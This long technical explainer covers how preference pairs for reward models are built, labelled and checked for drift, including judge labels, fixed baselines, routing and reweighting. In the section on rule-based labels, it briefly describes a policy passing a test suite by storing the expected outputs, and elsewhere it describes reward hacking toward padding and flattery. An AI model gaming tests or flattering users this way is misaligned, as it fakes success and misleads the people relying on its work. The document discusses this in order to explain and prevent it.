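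People comparing two answers side by side often chose the style that seemed to lose votes online. A discussion site might reasonably want its reward model to predict votes, but in a medical or legal assistant, explicit reasoning is worth having even if readers find it dull. Meta's experience with heart emojis shows what a policy can learn when it is trained for engagement.

### Labels from rules

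A rule can avoid questions of taste by checking something definite. A program can count words, run a test suite on code or look for a required warning, then mark the answer that passes as preferred. The check gives the same result every time and does not depend on which model wrote the answer.

A rule produces a pair only when one answer passes and the other fails. If the policy passes with probability *p*, two independent answers differ in this way with probability 2p(1 − p). That is half of all pairs when the policy passes 50% of the time, but only 9.5% when it passes 95%. As the policy improves, the developer has to generate more answers for each usable pair or find harder prompts.

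A rule-based label records exactly whether a response satisfies the rule, but the rule may cover only part of what the developer wants. Suppose a test suite checks a function on three inputs, and the policy writes code that stores the three expected outputs. This code passes every time, so it is ranked above a real solution that fails a test because of one small bug. Adding tests helps, because the developer can see and change the rule directly, which isn't possible with a judge's preferences.

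Safety policies are harder to turn into rules, because someone or something has to decide what an answer contains. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses a method that stores attributes for each prompt and answer, applies rules that a logic solver has checked for errors, and records how the attributes and rules led to the label. An auditor can trace a suspicious label to a particular attribute or rule, but a wrong attribute can still produce a wrong label even when the logic is correct. The paper also cites evidence that LLM judges of harmfulness can perform close to chance on red-teaming prompts, which people write to provoke bad behaviour. This makes traceable rules attractive even if they cover fewer cases.

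### Pairs made by damaging a good answer

A developer can create a mistake instead of waiting for the policy to make one. For example, a model takes working code and changes "less than" to "less than or equal to", so that a loop runs one time too many. The original becomes the chosen answer and the edited copy becomes the rejected one. The developer should run tests on both, because some edits break nothing and others fix a bug that was already there.

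A model that inserts a bug into good code may also add a comment explaining the bug, and a reward model could then identify the better version just by looking for such comments. Removing the comments fixes this, but the damaged copy may still differ in length or style. A further precaution is to make harmless edits to the good version too, such as renaming variables, so that signs of editing no longer reveal which version is worse.

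Such pairs help teach a reward model to notice one kind of error, because almost everything else stays the same. Answers in real comparisons differ in more ways, and the judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested did much worse when the answers also differed in tone and formatting. Inserted bugs may also differ from the policy's own mistakes. For example, a reward model trained on off-by-one errors may learn little about code that runs without errors but solves the wrong problem.

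### Scores turned into pairs

Many datasets contain a score for each answer instead of comparisons. The simplest way to convert scores into comparisons is to label the higher-scoring answer as preferred and drop ties. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converted scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses this way to test reward models and judges.

A small gap between two scores may be nothing but error. Suppose each score equals the answer's true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances add, so the error in the gap has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.71. If the errors follow a normal distribution,

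chance of the right order = Φ(true gap / 0.71),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. A true gap of 0.2 gives the right order 61% of the time, and a true gap of 1.5 gives it 98% of the time.

The developer sees only the recorded gap, which is less reliable because, when the gap is large, errors have often helped to widen it. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that true gaps are also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation as the errors.

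| Gap | Right order if this is the true gap | Right order if this is the recorded gap | Pairs with at least this recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61% | 58% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 69% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 92% | 84% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 93% | 13% |

Requiring a minimum gap between two responses' scores produces cleaner labels but discards most of the data. It removes the close pairs, from which a reward model would learn fine distinctions.

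A minimum gap does not protect against a bias that affects many scores in the same way. Suppose a judge adds 1.0 to every long answer, and a short answer is truly better than a long one by 0.5. The recorded gap will average 0.5 in favour of the long answer, and with the same random errors, the label will be wrong 76% of the time. If the developer keeps only recorded gaps of at least 1.0, 93% of the remaining labels will be wrong, because random error has to shift the gap by at least 1.5 for the short answer to win by enough, but by only 0.5 for the long one.

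The same bonus would cancel if both answers were long, which is another reason to pair answers of similar length. Likewise, taking both scores from the same rater cancels that rater's general strictness.

Scoring answers separately also avoids position bias. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared the two approaches on a sample of 1,000 human-labelled pairs from datasets on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. When Llama 3.1 405B scored each answer, its preferences agreed with people's 79.3%, 74.3% and 81.6% of the time. When it chose between the answers directly, the figures were 72.8%, 68.1% and 60.3%. Those figures average both orders, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get 50%. Position bias may therefore explain part of the gap, and a developer could reduce that bias by combining the two orders into one label.

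### Human labels or judge labels

The strongest argument for judge labels is their price. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs from $1 to more than $10, and a judge's less than $0.01. Annotators for PRIMEAPE earned an average of $25 an hour and spent 12 minutes on each pair, so five judgments with written reasons cost $5.

Judges can also apply one set of guidelines to every pair and start on a new kind of prompt the day it appears. If a small team discovers that its guidelines are wrong, it can rewrite them and relabel everything overnight. With human annotators, the same mistake might take months of work to correct.

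More labels do not reduce a judge's bias, so the bias limits how much the extra labels help. If it shifts the measured preference for some kind of answer by 5 percentage points, about 100 unbiased human labels are as accurate. Judges are therefore most useful where many different comparisons need labels and the judges' biases are small, or where a rule can decide the comparison.

The best test would be to train the same reward model twice on the same pairs, once with human labels and once with a judge's, then compare each version's preferences with new choices from other people. Driss and colleagues' arena data would suit this test because it has both kinds of label for the same answers. Benchmark tables are a poor substitute because the reward models in them also differ in their prompts, answers and underlying language models.

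Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that nobody has worked out the right balance between human and judge labels across all domains. Early RLAIF papers claimed that judges could replace people entirely, especially on chat tasks. Later work that included reasoning found it better to send the hardest pairs to people and most of the rest to judges. Lambert says the question remains open partly because academic researchers struggle to get high-quality human data. The laboratories that have such data treat it as a competitive advantage, so they have little reason to publish the comparison.

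## Fixed baselines and the detection of drift

A preference label records a judgment made at one moment. A developer may train a reward model in March and still use it in October, when the policy writes differently, users ask for different things and a newer judge labels the pairs. Drift is any change of this kind that makes a reward model less accurate. To detect it, the developer needs a fixed baseline to measure against.

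### What a baseline holds fixed

A fixed baseline set consists of carefully labelled preference pairs that the developer keeps out of training and never alters. The reward model scores both answers in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher. Suppose one version of a reward model gets 74% and the next gets 70%. Both versions ranked the same answers to the same prompts against the same labels, so the difference must come from the reward models. If the developer had changed the test set between versions, accuracy could also have fallen because a better policy produced answers that were closer in quality and harder to rank, because stricter annotators supplied the labels, or because the new prompts covered harder subjects.

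Offline data works well as a fixed baseline for detecting drift because each prompt has two answers to compare, and several people can check each label before the pair enters the set. Live logs rarely include a second answer or labels that several people have checked.

Accuracy measured on even a good baseline is only an estimate. On 2,000 pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% has a 95% interval of about ±2 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) = 0.020). If a developer tested two versions on separate sets of 2,000 pairs, the interval for their difference would be about ±2.8 points. Testing both on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs they rank differently affect the difference. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, the interval is about ±1.4 points. Small subsets give much less precise estimates, so with 200 pairs in one language, the interval for a single accuracy of 70%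 is more than ±6 points.

Wrong labels limit how high a score can go. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, then

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × true accuracy + e × (1 − true accuracy).

If 15% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 78%, and a perfect model scores 85%. The errors also make progress harder to see, since each point of real improvement raises the score by only 0.7 points.

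The formula fails when the reward model makes the same mistakes as the labels. Suppose the 15% of labels that are wrong all come from a judge's preference for longer answers. A reward model with the same preference could match every label and score 100%, although it is right on only 85% of the pairs. A reward model that is always right would score 85%, so a developer choosing between them by this baseline would pick the worse one because it shares the judge's preference.

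Using several judges reduces this problem only partly. For the factual questions in *RewardBench 2*, a newer public test set, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had two language models assess each answer independently, kept the labels on which both agreed and spot-checked the results. Two models can still agree on a mistake, and human checks on a random sample of the agreed labels would estimate how often this happens.

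### Ageing and leakage

The answers in a fixed evaluation set can go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared the stored answers in five factual benchmarks with current facts, using questions whose answers change over time. Its measure of drift ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ. Both came out in 2019, so ageing evidently depends on subject matter as well as release date. A question about who currently holds an office goes out of date sooner than one about the boiling point of water. When the stored answer is outdated, a reward model that prefers the current answer is marked wrong.

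The answers in a baseline also become outdated. They come from the models that were available when the developer built the set, and a newer policy may make subtler mistakes. A reward model's score on the baseline can stay the same even if it fails to detect these newer mistakes.

One remedy is to collect the set again. The human-preference test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 models, and the paper notes that researchers can repeat the collection at any time to cover new models and changed preferences. But the new set is a new baseline, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones. The developer can compare results across the two sets by running the same reward model on both. If that model gets 70% on the old set and 64% on the new one, a later model that gets 67% on the new set is 3 points better, even though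 its score is below the old 70%.

A fresh collection also helps against leakage, where baseline pairs get into the training data. If a reward model that is normally right 70% of the time has memorised the labels of a tenth of the pairs, it will score 73%. Leakage is especially likely with public sets, because other developers may copy their prompts into new datasets. Most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished queries from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked them for overlap with twenty widely used benchmarks.

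A baseline can lose value even if no pair leaks. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions of a reward model, any two of which disagree on 10% of 2,000 pairs. By luck alone, the best version will score about 0.9 points above the average. If the team keeps that version and repeats the process, it gradually favors models that happen to fit that particular set. Malik and colleagues saw signs of something similar in the original RewardBench. Scores on the old and new sets matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik's team had trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the old set.

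Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Overtuning cannot explain all of that drop, and the change in format alone could account for much of it. In the original, a reward model chooses between two answers, while in most of RewardBench 2 it has to find the one good answer among four. A model that ranks the good answer above any given bad one 90% of the time, independently for each, will rank it above all three only 73% of the time.

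### New prompts and new answers

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish two kinds of drift in what a reward model has to score. In a *prompt shift*, users ask for different things, and in a *response shift*, a different model answers the same prompts. To study prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but took new answers from two versions of Llama 3 and had GPT-4 label the pairs.

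One study compared ordinary reward models with the scores from a DPO-trained policy, which depend on how much more probable training has made an answer. The two were equally accurate on familiar data. Both lost accuracy in tests that mixed both kinds of distribution shift, but the ordinary reward model did better in 95% of the runs. A developer who labels new data with a DPO policy should therefore check the policy's accuracy on that data, even if it does well on the baseline.

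Response shift is hard to avoid because policy training causes it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more data from the original policy would not prevent it. A reward model cannot match people's preferences perfectly on every possible answer, so training finds the best fit for the answers in the data. Once the policy writes different answers, another fit would be better, but even unlimited pairs from the original policy would still produce the fit for the original answers.

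Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy is likelier to write. The weight of a pair is

[π(A) × π(B)] / [ρ(A) × ρ(B)],

where π and ρ are the probabilities of each answer under the current and original policies. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. A large reward model stood in for human judges throughout.

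The weights probably explain only part of the gain. They are based on probability ratios that can be extreme, so the researchers raised each ratio to the power 0.001. As a result, a pair that is a million times more probable under the current policy gets less than 2% extra weight. The method also measures the policy's movement from its latest version instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method.

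An out-of-date reward model can be little better than guessing on new preference data. Nie and colleagues, the Meta team behind the character chatbots, tested each reward model on batches of real comparisons collected after its training. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the models scored about 55–60% on one type of chat data and 50–55% on the other. After the team added a new batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch was much higher, and one model reached 74% and 67% on the two types. Each batch brought new prompts as well as new answers, so these figures combine the effects of several kinds of drift. Accuracy on older batches stayed about the same or rose slightly, so a baseline made only of old batches would have shown no problem.

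According to *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), a reward model trained on answers from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models agreed with human assessors only 56% of the time on pairs of answers from the developers' own model. Drift is probably not the only cause, since two answers from the same model tend to be similar and therefore harder to rank.

Good accuracy on a fixed set also does not guarantee good results in policy training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good policies if they were well matched to the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in policy training. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved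 the policy.

The reward's accuracy does not always collapse as the policy changes, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward, after adjusting the estimates to match actual success rates. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of its answers against a key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true success rate, so the policy never learned to earn undeserved rewards. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the judge scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time. The result comes from short runs on questions with a definite answer. Without an answer key, a developer would have needed people to check whether the reward was still accurate.

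### Fresh comparisons for each new policy

The usual way to keep a reward model accurate is to collect new comparisons whenever the policy changes. Meta's team did this for the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators supplied comparisons in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning the team collected some comparisons of answers from the latest models. It held out 1,000 pairs from every batch for testing, which produced a series of fixed baselines, each representing a different stage of the policy.

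Comparing accuracy across such batches can be misleading. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model by how strongly annotators preferred one answer. The last two columns show two hypothetical batches.

| Annotators' preference | Accuracy | Early batch | Late batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 25% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 25% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 30% |
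| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 25% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | | 66.0% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy falls by more than 4 points even though the reward model's accuracy at each level of preference is unchanged. Meta's real batches also contained more near-ties as the policy improved. A developer should therefore compare accuracy within each level before concluding that the reward model has got worse.

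Developers also have to decide whether to keep old comparisons. The Llama 2 team kept even the public datasets it had started with, because it saw no harm from them and hoped they would make reward hacking harder. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for the image-reading part of Llama 3, the team kept only recent batches and dropped those too far from the current policy, for example after a change of base model. That team was training the policy directly with DPO, where old answers may do more harm than in a reward model.

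Relying only on recent material is also risky. The third version of Llama 2's policy learned only from answers that the second version had written, and it got worse at rhyming in poems. The team then added back the best answers from all earlier versions and reported that this fixed the problem. Old test prompts are useful too, because a set drawn only from this month's traffic may contain no poems and so miss a decline like this one.

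### Changes in the people who judge

The labels can change even when the prompts and answers do not. To find out whether people's standards had risen, Chen and colleagues selected 1,260,967 blind Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions had stayed the same. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.1% of the time over the whole period, and for the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

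Over 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start, with a margin of error of about 2 points. (The stronger model's share had fallen in 2023, when there were fewer votes.) This is a good reason to build a baseline from comparisons. A thumbs-down, a heart or a satisfaction rating from 1 to 4 has a less stable meaning than a preference pair, so a developer who pools thumbs-down ratings from two different years may be mixing two standards.

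The rise came partly from the same voters becoming harsher, by 1.90 points a month, and partly from new voters, since those who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues also controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, which hardly changed the result. But voters wrote new prompts each time, and the data contain no text, so these controls may have missed some change in the prompts. The votes also cannot show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws.

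Some changes of mind are only noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice, and they did so more often when it involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied without a clear direction.

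The researchers also trained simple models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 5–16% higher for unstable participants than for stable ones, and it grew over time for the unstable group. Decisions about kidneys are unlike judgments of chatbot answers, so the percentages may not apply to chatbot preference data. The design is still useful, because repeating a question within one session gives an estimate of ordinary inconsistency. If annotators reverse 15% of their choices within an hour and 22% after six months, ordinary inconsistency can explain all but 7 points of the six-month rate.

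People may also change their minds about an answer after using it. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) often revised their first ratings, especially of accuracy and relevance, after acting on a model's advice. Their standards may not have changed, since they had learned something new about the answer. To avoid mistaking such revisions for drift, a developer should compare ratings given after similar delays, rather than last year's follow-up ratings with this year's immediate ones.

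### Changes in the judge

A language model used as a judge can change without the developer's knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in March and June 2023, under the same product name. Companies often offer dated versions that are meant to stay the same, along with a general name that is reassigned to newer versions. A developer who uses the general name may get a different judge from one month to the next. Even a dated version can behave differently if the provider changes its system prompt or the maximum length of its answers.

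The developer can cause the same problem by editing the judge's instructions. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends treating rubrics, prompts, thresholds and the rules for combining scores as parts of the reward. The developer should record their versions alongside the reward model's version. Without that record, a developer who sees a sudden rise in preferences for short answers may be unable to tell whether the policy, the judge or the judge's prompt caused it.

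### What live signals can detect

Live signals come from current prompts and answers, so they can reveal problems that no fixed set contains. They are best at detecting large, sudden failures. If a release breaks a tool and thumbs-down rise from 2% to 3% of rated answers, a developer needs only about 3,800 rated answers from before the release and 3,800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change (at the usual 5% significance level). A popular product could collect that many within hours.

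Slow drift is much harder to see. To detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, the developer needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.022 × 0.978) / 0.002²,

or about 80,000 rated answers in each period. If users rate one answer in a hundred, that means 8 million answers. The real requirement is higher, because the formula treats several ratings from one person as independent.

A real change in the acceptance rate may have nothing to do with answer quality. Suppose users accept 60% of a model's answers on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. When hard tasks are 20% of use, overall acceptance is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%. If hard tasks grow to 50% of use, acceptance falls to 45% with no change in the model. Even if the model improved to 63% on easy tasks and 33% on hard ones, acceptance would still fall to 48%. Users may be bringing harder tasks because they trust the model more.

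Interface changes have a similar effect. A more visible thumbs-down button changes how likely users are to give feedback, so complaints may rise even if users are as satisfied as before.

Rising standards can also hide improvement from a developer who tracks only how often users vote "both are bad". These votes made up 19.4% of all Chatbot Arena votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Yet an average model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from the start.

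Keeping an old model in use helps to separate these effects. For each of eighteen unchanged models, Chen and colleagues used pairs that did not include that model to estimate how much harsher voters had become. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. A product team could similarly keep a small random group of users on the previous version of the policy. If thumbs-down ratings rise equally for both versions, the new policy is probably not the cause. Some users would get a worse model for a while, and the team would still need tens of thousands of ratings from each group to detect a small change.

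Developers can also monitor the reward model itself. The 2025 survey suggests tracking the distribution of its scores, how often different checkers disagree, and answers that get an unusually high reward but do poorly on an independent check. Those answers are a better place to look for flaws than the average score, which rises with reward hacking as well as with real improvement.

### A procedure for finding the cause

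When a live measure changes, a developer can look for the cause by holding different things fixed in turn. The table starts with the checks that need the fewest resources.

| Step | What it isolates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare live rates within each type of task | A change in the mix of tasks | Harder prompts within a type; changes in who reacts |
| Score the fixed set again | A change in the reward model or its software | Problems with prompts and answers unlike the old ones |
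| Have people relabel old pairs | A change in preferences or annotators' standards | New prompts and new kinds of answer |
| Run the judge again on frozen pairs | A change in the judge or its instructions | A bias the judge has always had |
| Have people compare answers to a random sample of new prompts | The reward model's errors on current use | A taste that annotators share with users |

For the first step, the developer applies the old mix of tasks to the new acceptance rates. In the earlier example, this gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, the old figure, so the change in tasks explains the whole fall. The developer must assign task types based on the prompt, not on how well the model answered. Testing too many types produces false alarms. With 20 types tested weekly at a 5% significance level, about one will appear to change each week by chance.

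Scoring the fixed set of preference pairs again takes only minutes. An unchanged reward model should give nearly the same scores. If it doesn't, someone may have altered the software, for example by changing how it formats the conversation. If the team has retrained the reward model, a fall in accuracy shows retraining damaged something the model used to do well. If accuracy hasn't changed, the cause of any problem lies elsewhere, or in something the old pairs don't cover.

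To check for changes in the annotators, the developer has them relabel a few hundred old pairs without seeing the original labels. The old pairs are mixed with recent ones so that annotators do not treat them differently. The developer then compares the rate of changed labels with the annotators' ordinary inconsistency on repeated pairs. If the rate is higher than that among people who labelled the pairs the first time, their judgment has changed. If it is higher only among new recruits, the cause is probably a different pool or different training. Asking one group to follow the original written guidelines and another to give a personal preference helps to separate a change in how annotators apply the rules from a change in what people like.

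The developer should also test the judge for drift by running it on frozen pairs in both orders and comparing the verdicts with the stored ones. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per judgment, judging 2,000 pairs twice would cost under $40. A changed verdict may be an improvement, so the developer should check whether the new verdicts agree with the human labels more or less often than the old ones did.

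The last step is the most expensive and the only one that tests the reward model on current use. The sample has to be random because a sample of complaints would consist mostly of failures. The developer needs about 1,400 comparisons in each of two separate samples to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65%.

New traffic combines new prompts with new answers. To separate their effects, the developer can have both the old and the current policy answer a sample of old prompts and a sample of new ones. Suppose the reward model is right on 70% of pairs when the old policy answers old prompts, 69% when it answers new prompts, and 62% when the current policy answers old prompts. The new answers are the likely cause of the drop in accuracy. The developer should also check how often annotators agree on each group of pairs, since the current policy's answers may be closer in quality and therefore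 harder to rank.

These steps can all miss a change that affects everyone at once. Suppose users, annotators and the people whose labels train the judge all gradually come to like flattering answers more. Live approval rises, which looks like progress. The fixed set shows no problem if its pairs rarely differ in flattery, and relabelling those pairs then changes little. In the new comparisons, annotators prefer the flattering answers that the reward model has learned to score highly. As OpenAI found with GPT-4o, good results in offline and A/B tests do not rule out a growing problem that neither measures.

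A developer who anticipates this can add pairs to the baseline in which one answer is frank and the other flattering, but both state the same facts. Relabelling those pairs every few months would reveal any growing preference for flattery, but not whether the reward model should follow it. The developer would have to decide that on other grounds, such as whether people who receive flattering advice make worse decisions.

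## Expanding human data with synthetic labels

Fixing a reward model's known errors usually takes more preference pairs than people can label. LLM judges can label the rest cheaply, but adding more of their labels doesn't reduce their biases. Developers therefore need a way to use a few thousand human labels to control the quality of a much larger number of synthetic ones.

### New labels, new answers and new prompts

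The simplest way to expand human data is to label more of the existing pairs. If people have labelled a random 10,000 of a developer's 100,000 pairs, a judge can label the other 90,000. The prompts and answers stay the same, so the judge's mistakes are the only new errors. The developer can measure them by running the judge on the 10,000 human-labelled pairs.

Adding new answers to existing prompts brings more risks. Fresh answers from the current policy are useful, but if one strong model writes all the better answers, the reward model may learn to recognise that model's style. A judge related to the model that wrote the answers may also favour them, a bias that Li and colleagues measured and called preference leakage. The old human labels are little help in checking for these problems, because a label that ranks A above B gives almost no information about a new answer C.

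New prompts are the riskiest addition. A model asked to write user requests may produce tidy, self-contained ones, while real users leave out context and ask for odd things. Invented prompts also have no real user behind them, so annotators have no actual intent to judge the answers against. Each new prompt also needs new answers and labels, which can add errors. Prompts taken from user logs are realistic, but they still need those answers and labels.

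### Routing pairs between judges and people

Developers can add labels to existing pairs by routing, where a judge labels the clear cases and people label the rest. A developer might call a case clear if the judge gives the same verdict with high confidence whichever response comes first.

Suppose the judge finds 70,000 of 100,000 pairs clear and labels 95% of them correctly. On the other 30,000, the judge is right only 60% of the time, while people are right 85% of the time. The judge alone would get 84.5% of all labels right, and routing the unclear pairs to people would raise this to 92%. At $5 for a human label, routing would cost about $150,000, compared with $500,000 for having people label everything.

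*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies the same idea during policy training, with a strong LLM judge instead of people. An ordinary reward model handles most comparisons. When its uncertainty is above a threshold, the comparison goes to the judge, which is slower and uses more compute because it writes out its verdict. The reward model was more uncertain on two public benchmarks than on data like its training set, so its uncertainty is a reasonable sign that a comparison differs from its training data.

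Routing fails when the judge is confidently wrong, because those pairs never reach a person. In the example, the judge mislabels 3,500 of its 70,000 clear pairs. Random errors at this rate would do little harm. But suppose 5,000 of the clear pairs compare a padded wrong answer with a short correct one, and the judge picks the padded answer in 3,000 of them. The labels for these pairs are then wrong 60% of the time, so the reward model learns to prefer padding to correctness. The 30,000 human labels don't prevent this, because they only cover pairs where the judge had no strong preference.

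Requiring several judges to agree helps only a little. Mikhailov and colleagues found that even the best judges can unanimously contradict the annotator. A better safeguard is to have people also label a random sample of the clear pairs. A sample of 1,000 would cost $5,000 and contain about 50 errors, about 43 of them involving padded answers, so anyone who read the errors would notice the pattern.

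### Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and model labels on a much larger scale. The Skywork team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, reduced them to 26 million, and used those to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. People checked labels under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots, which NVIDIA had forbidden for HelpSteer3, but had to make the final decision themselves. These human labels formed a "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set for training.

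The team repeated this process eight times, each time looking for more pairs like those the reward model got wrong. It tested the reward model on the gold set and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieved eight new pairs for each gold pair the model ranked wrongly, and 8(1 − *p*), rounded up, for each one the model ranked correctly with probability *p*. For example, it retrieved four pairs when the probability was 0.6 and one when it was 0.9. Several language models then labelled the new pairs after seeing similar human-labelled examples, and the team combined their votes.

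The second stage processed tens of millions of pairs without any human labelling. The team kept a pair unchanged if its existing label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair. A further filter kept a pair if its label matched the prediction of a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs and also matched the judgement of either the language models or the best reward model.

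This stage could leave wrong labels in place. A pair skipped relabelling if the reward model gave its existing label a probability even slightly above 0.5. If an old label favoured a padded answer and the reward model had the same bias, the label stayed. The model trained on human-verified pairs could catch some of these errors, but only if the human labels covered them.

The resulting reward models were nonetheless very good for their size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. An experimental version that also used the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6%. This suggests that many of the discarded labels were backwards, not just unreliable.

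The team also tested what each part of the process contributed, using a single round of the first stage. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points. In another test, with an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting reward model.

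The value of human labels depended heavily on how people made them. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators also had notes on the task and what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 when they had search engines and other tools. The three groups of pairs had already given scores up to 0.6 points apart before this labeling, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may not be real. A developer who pays for human labels but gives annotators no way to check the answers may get little more than a judge would provide.

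### Learning how much weight to give each label

Driss and colleagues learn a weight for every pair instead of keeping or discarding it as filtering does, using a small trusted set to decide which pairs help. They used the 155,577 single-turn, non-tied Chatbot Arena comparisons that Gemini 3 Flash had also labelled. Gemini matched the human vote 68% of the time, but this doesn't measure its accuracy, because the human votes also contain errors and differences in taste. The researchers also had 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the rankings.

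The trusted set, called the *target set*, represents what the developer wants the reward model to be good at. One target set, Expert, had 3,000 Arena votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts, with another 547 held back for testing. The other, STEM, had 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and programming, with the same number held back for testing. The STEM labels came from qualified annotators or known correct solutions.

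The reward model trains on the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight. All weights start at 1. After a segment of training, usually a tenth of a full run, the method calculates how a slightly higher weight on each pair would have changed the loss on the target set. This quantity is called a *metagradient*, because it is a gradient taken through the training process itself. The update is

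new weight = max(0, old weight − step size × metagradient).

If a pair's metagradient is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, its weight falls from 1 to 0.95. A pair that helps has a negative metagradient, so its weight rises. The method repeats these updates over several full training runs. Weights cannot fall below zero, so the method can ignore a wrong label but not reverse it, whereas the Skywork team's recycling of discarded pairs can reverse labels.

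Most of the experiments used a small reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. When it was trained on all the human votes with equal weights, it had a loss of 0.663 on the STEM test set. Giving each answer a 50% chance would give a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned very little from the votes about judging technical answers. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557. That is equivalent to giving the correct choice a probability of 0.57 every time, up from 0.52.

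To test synthetic labels, the researchers trained reward models on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other comparisons, and on both together, with Expert as the target. With equal weights, the model trained on human votes alone did best and the one trained on Gemini labels alone did poorly. The model trained on both came in between, so adding the Gemini labels to the human votes made the reward model worse. With learned weights, the model trained on Gemini labels alone came much closer to the one trained on human votes alone, and the model trained on both did best.

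This is direct evidence that human and synthetic labels can work better together than separately, and that simply pooling them can lose the benefits of both. But the Expert labels are also Arena votes, so the test favours training labels from the same source. Some of the Gemini labels that counted as errors may have been better judgments than the votes. With only 547 test pairs, accuracy would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and small differences in loss are also uncertain.

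The bot votes reduced performance most when they made up a large share of the data. Learned weights restored performance in nearly all of these mixtures. The weights of the bot votes fell during training, although the method had no information about which votes Arena had flagged.

Choosing a subset of the data was less effective than weighting all of it. In a comparison on the STEM test, the best selection method reached a loss of 0.619, while learned weights reached 0.578. Keeping only a small share of the data could also create a new bias. One method, TracIn, scores each pair by its estimated effect on the target loss. When it kept only the top 10% of the human votes, the shorter answer won in 81% of the remaining pairs, up from 40% in the full data. The reward model's loss rose to 1.74, far worse than guessing.

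### The cost of depending on a target set

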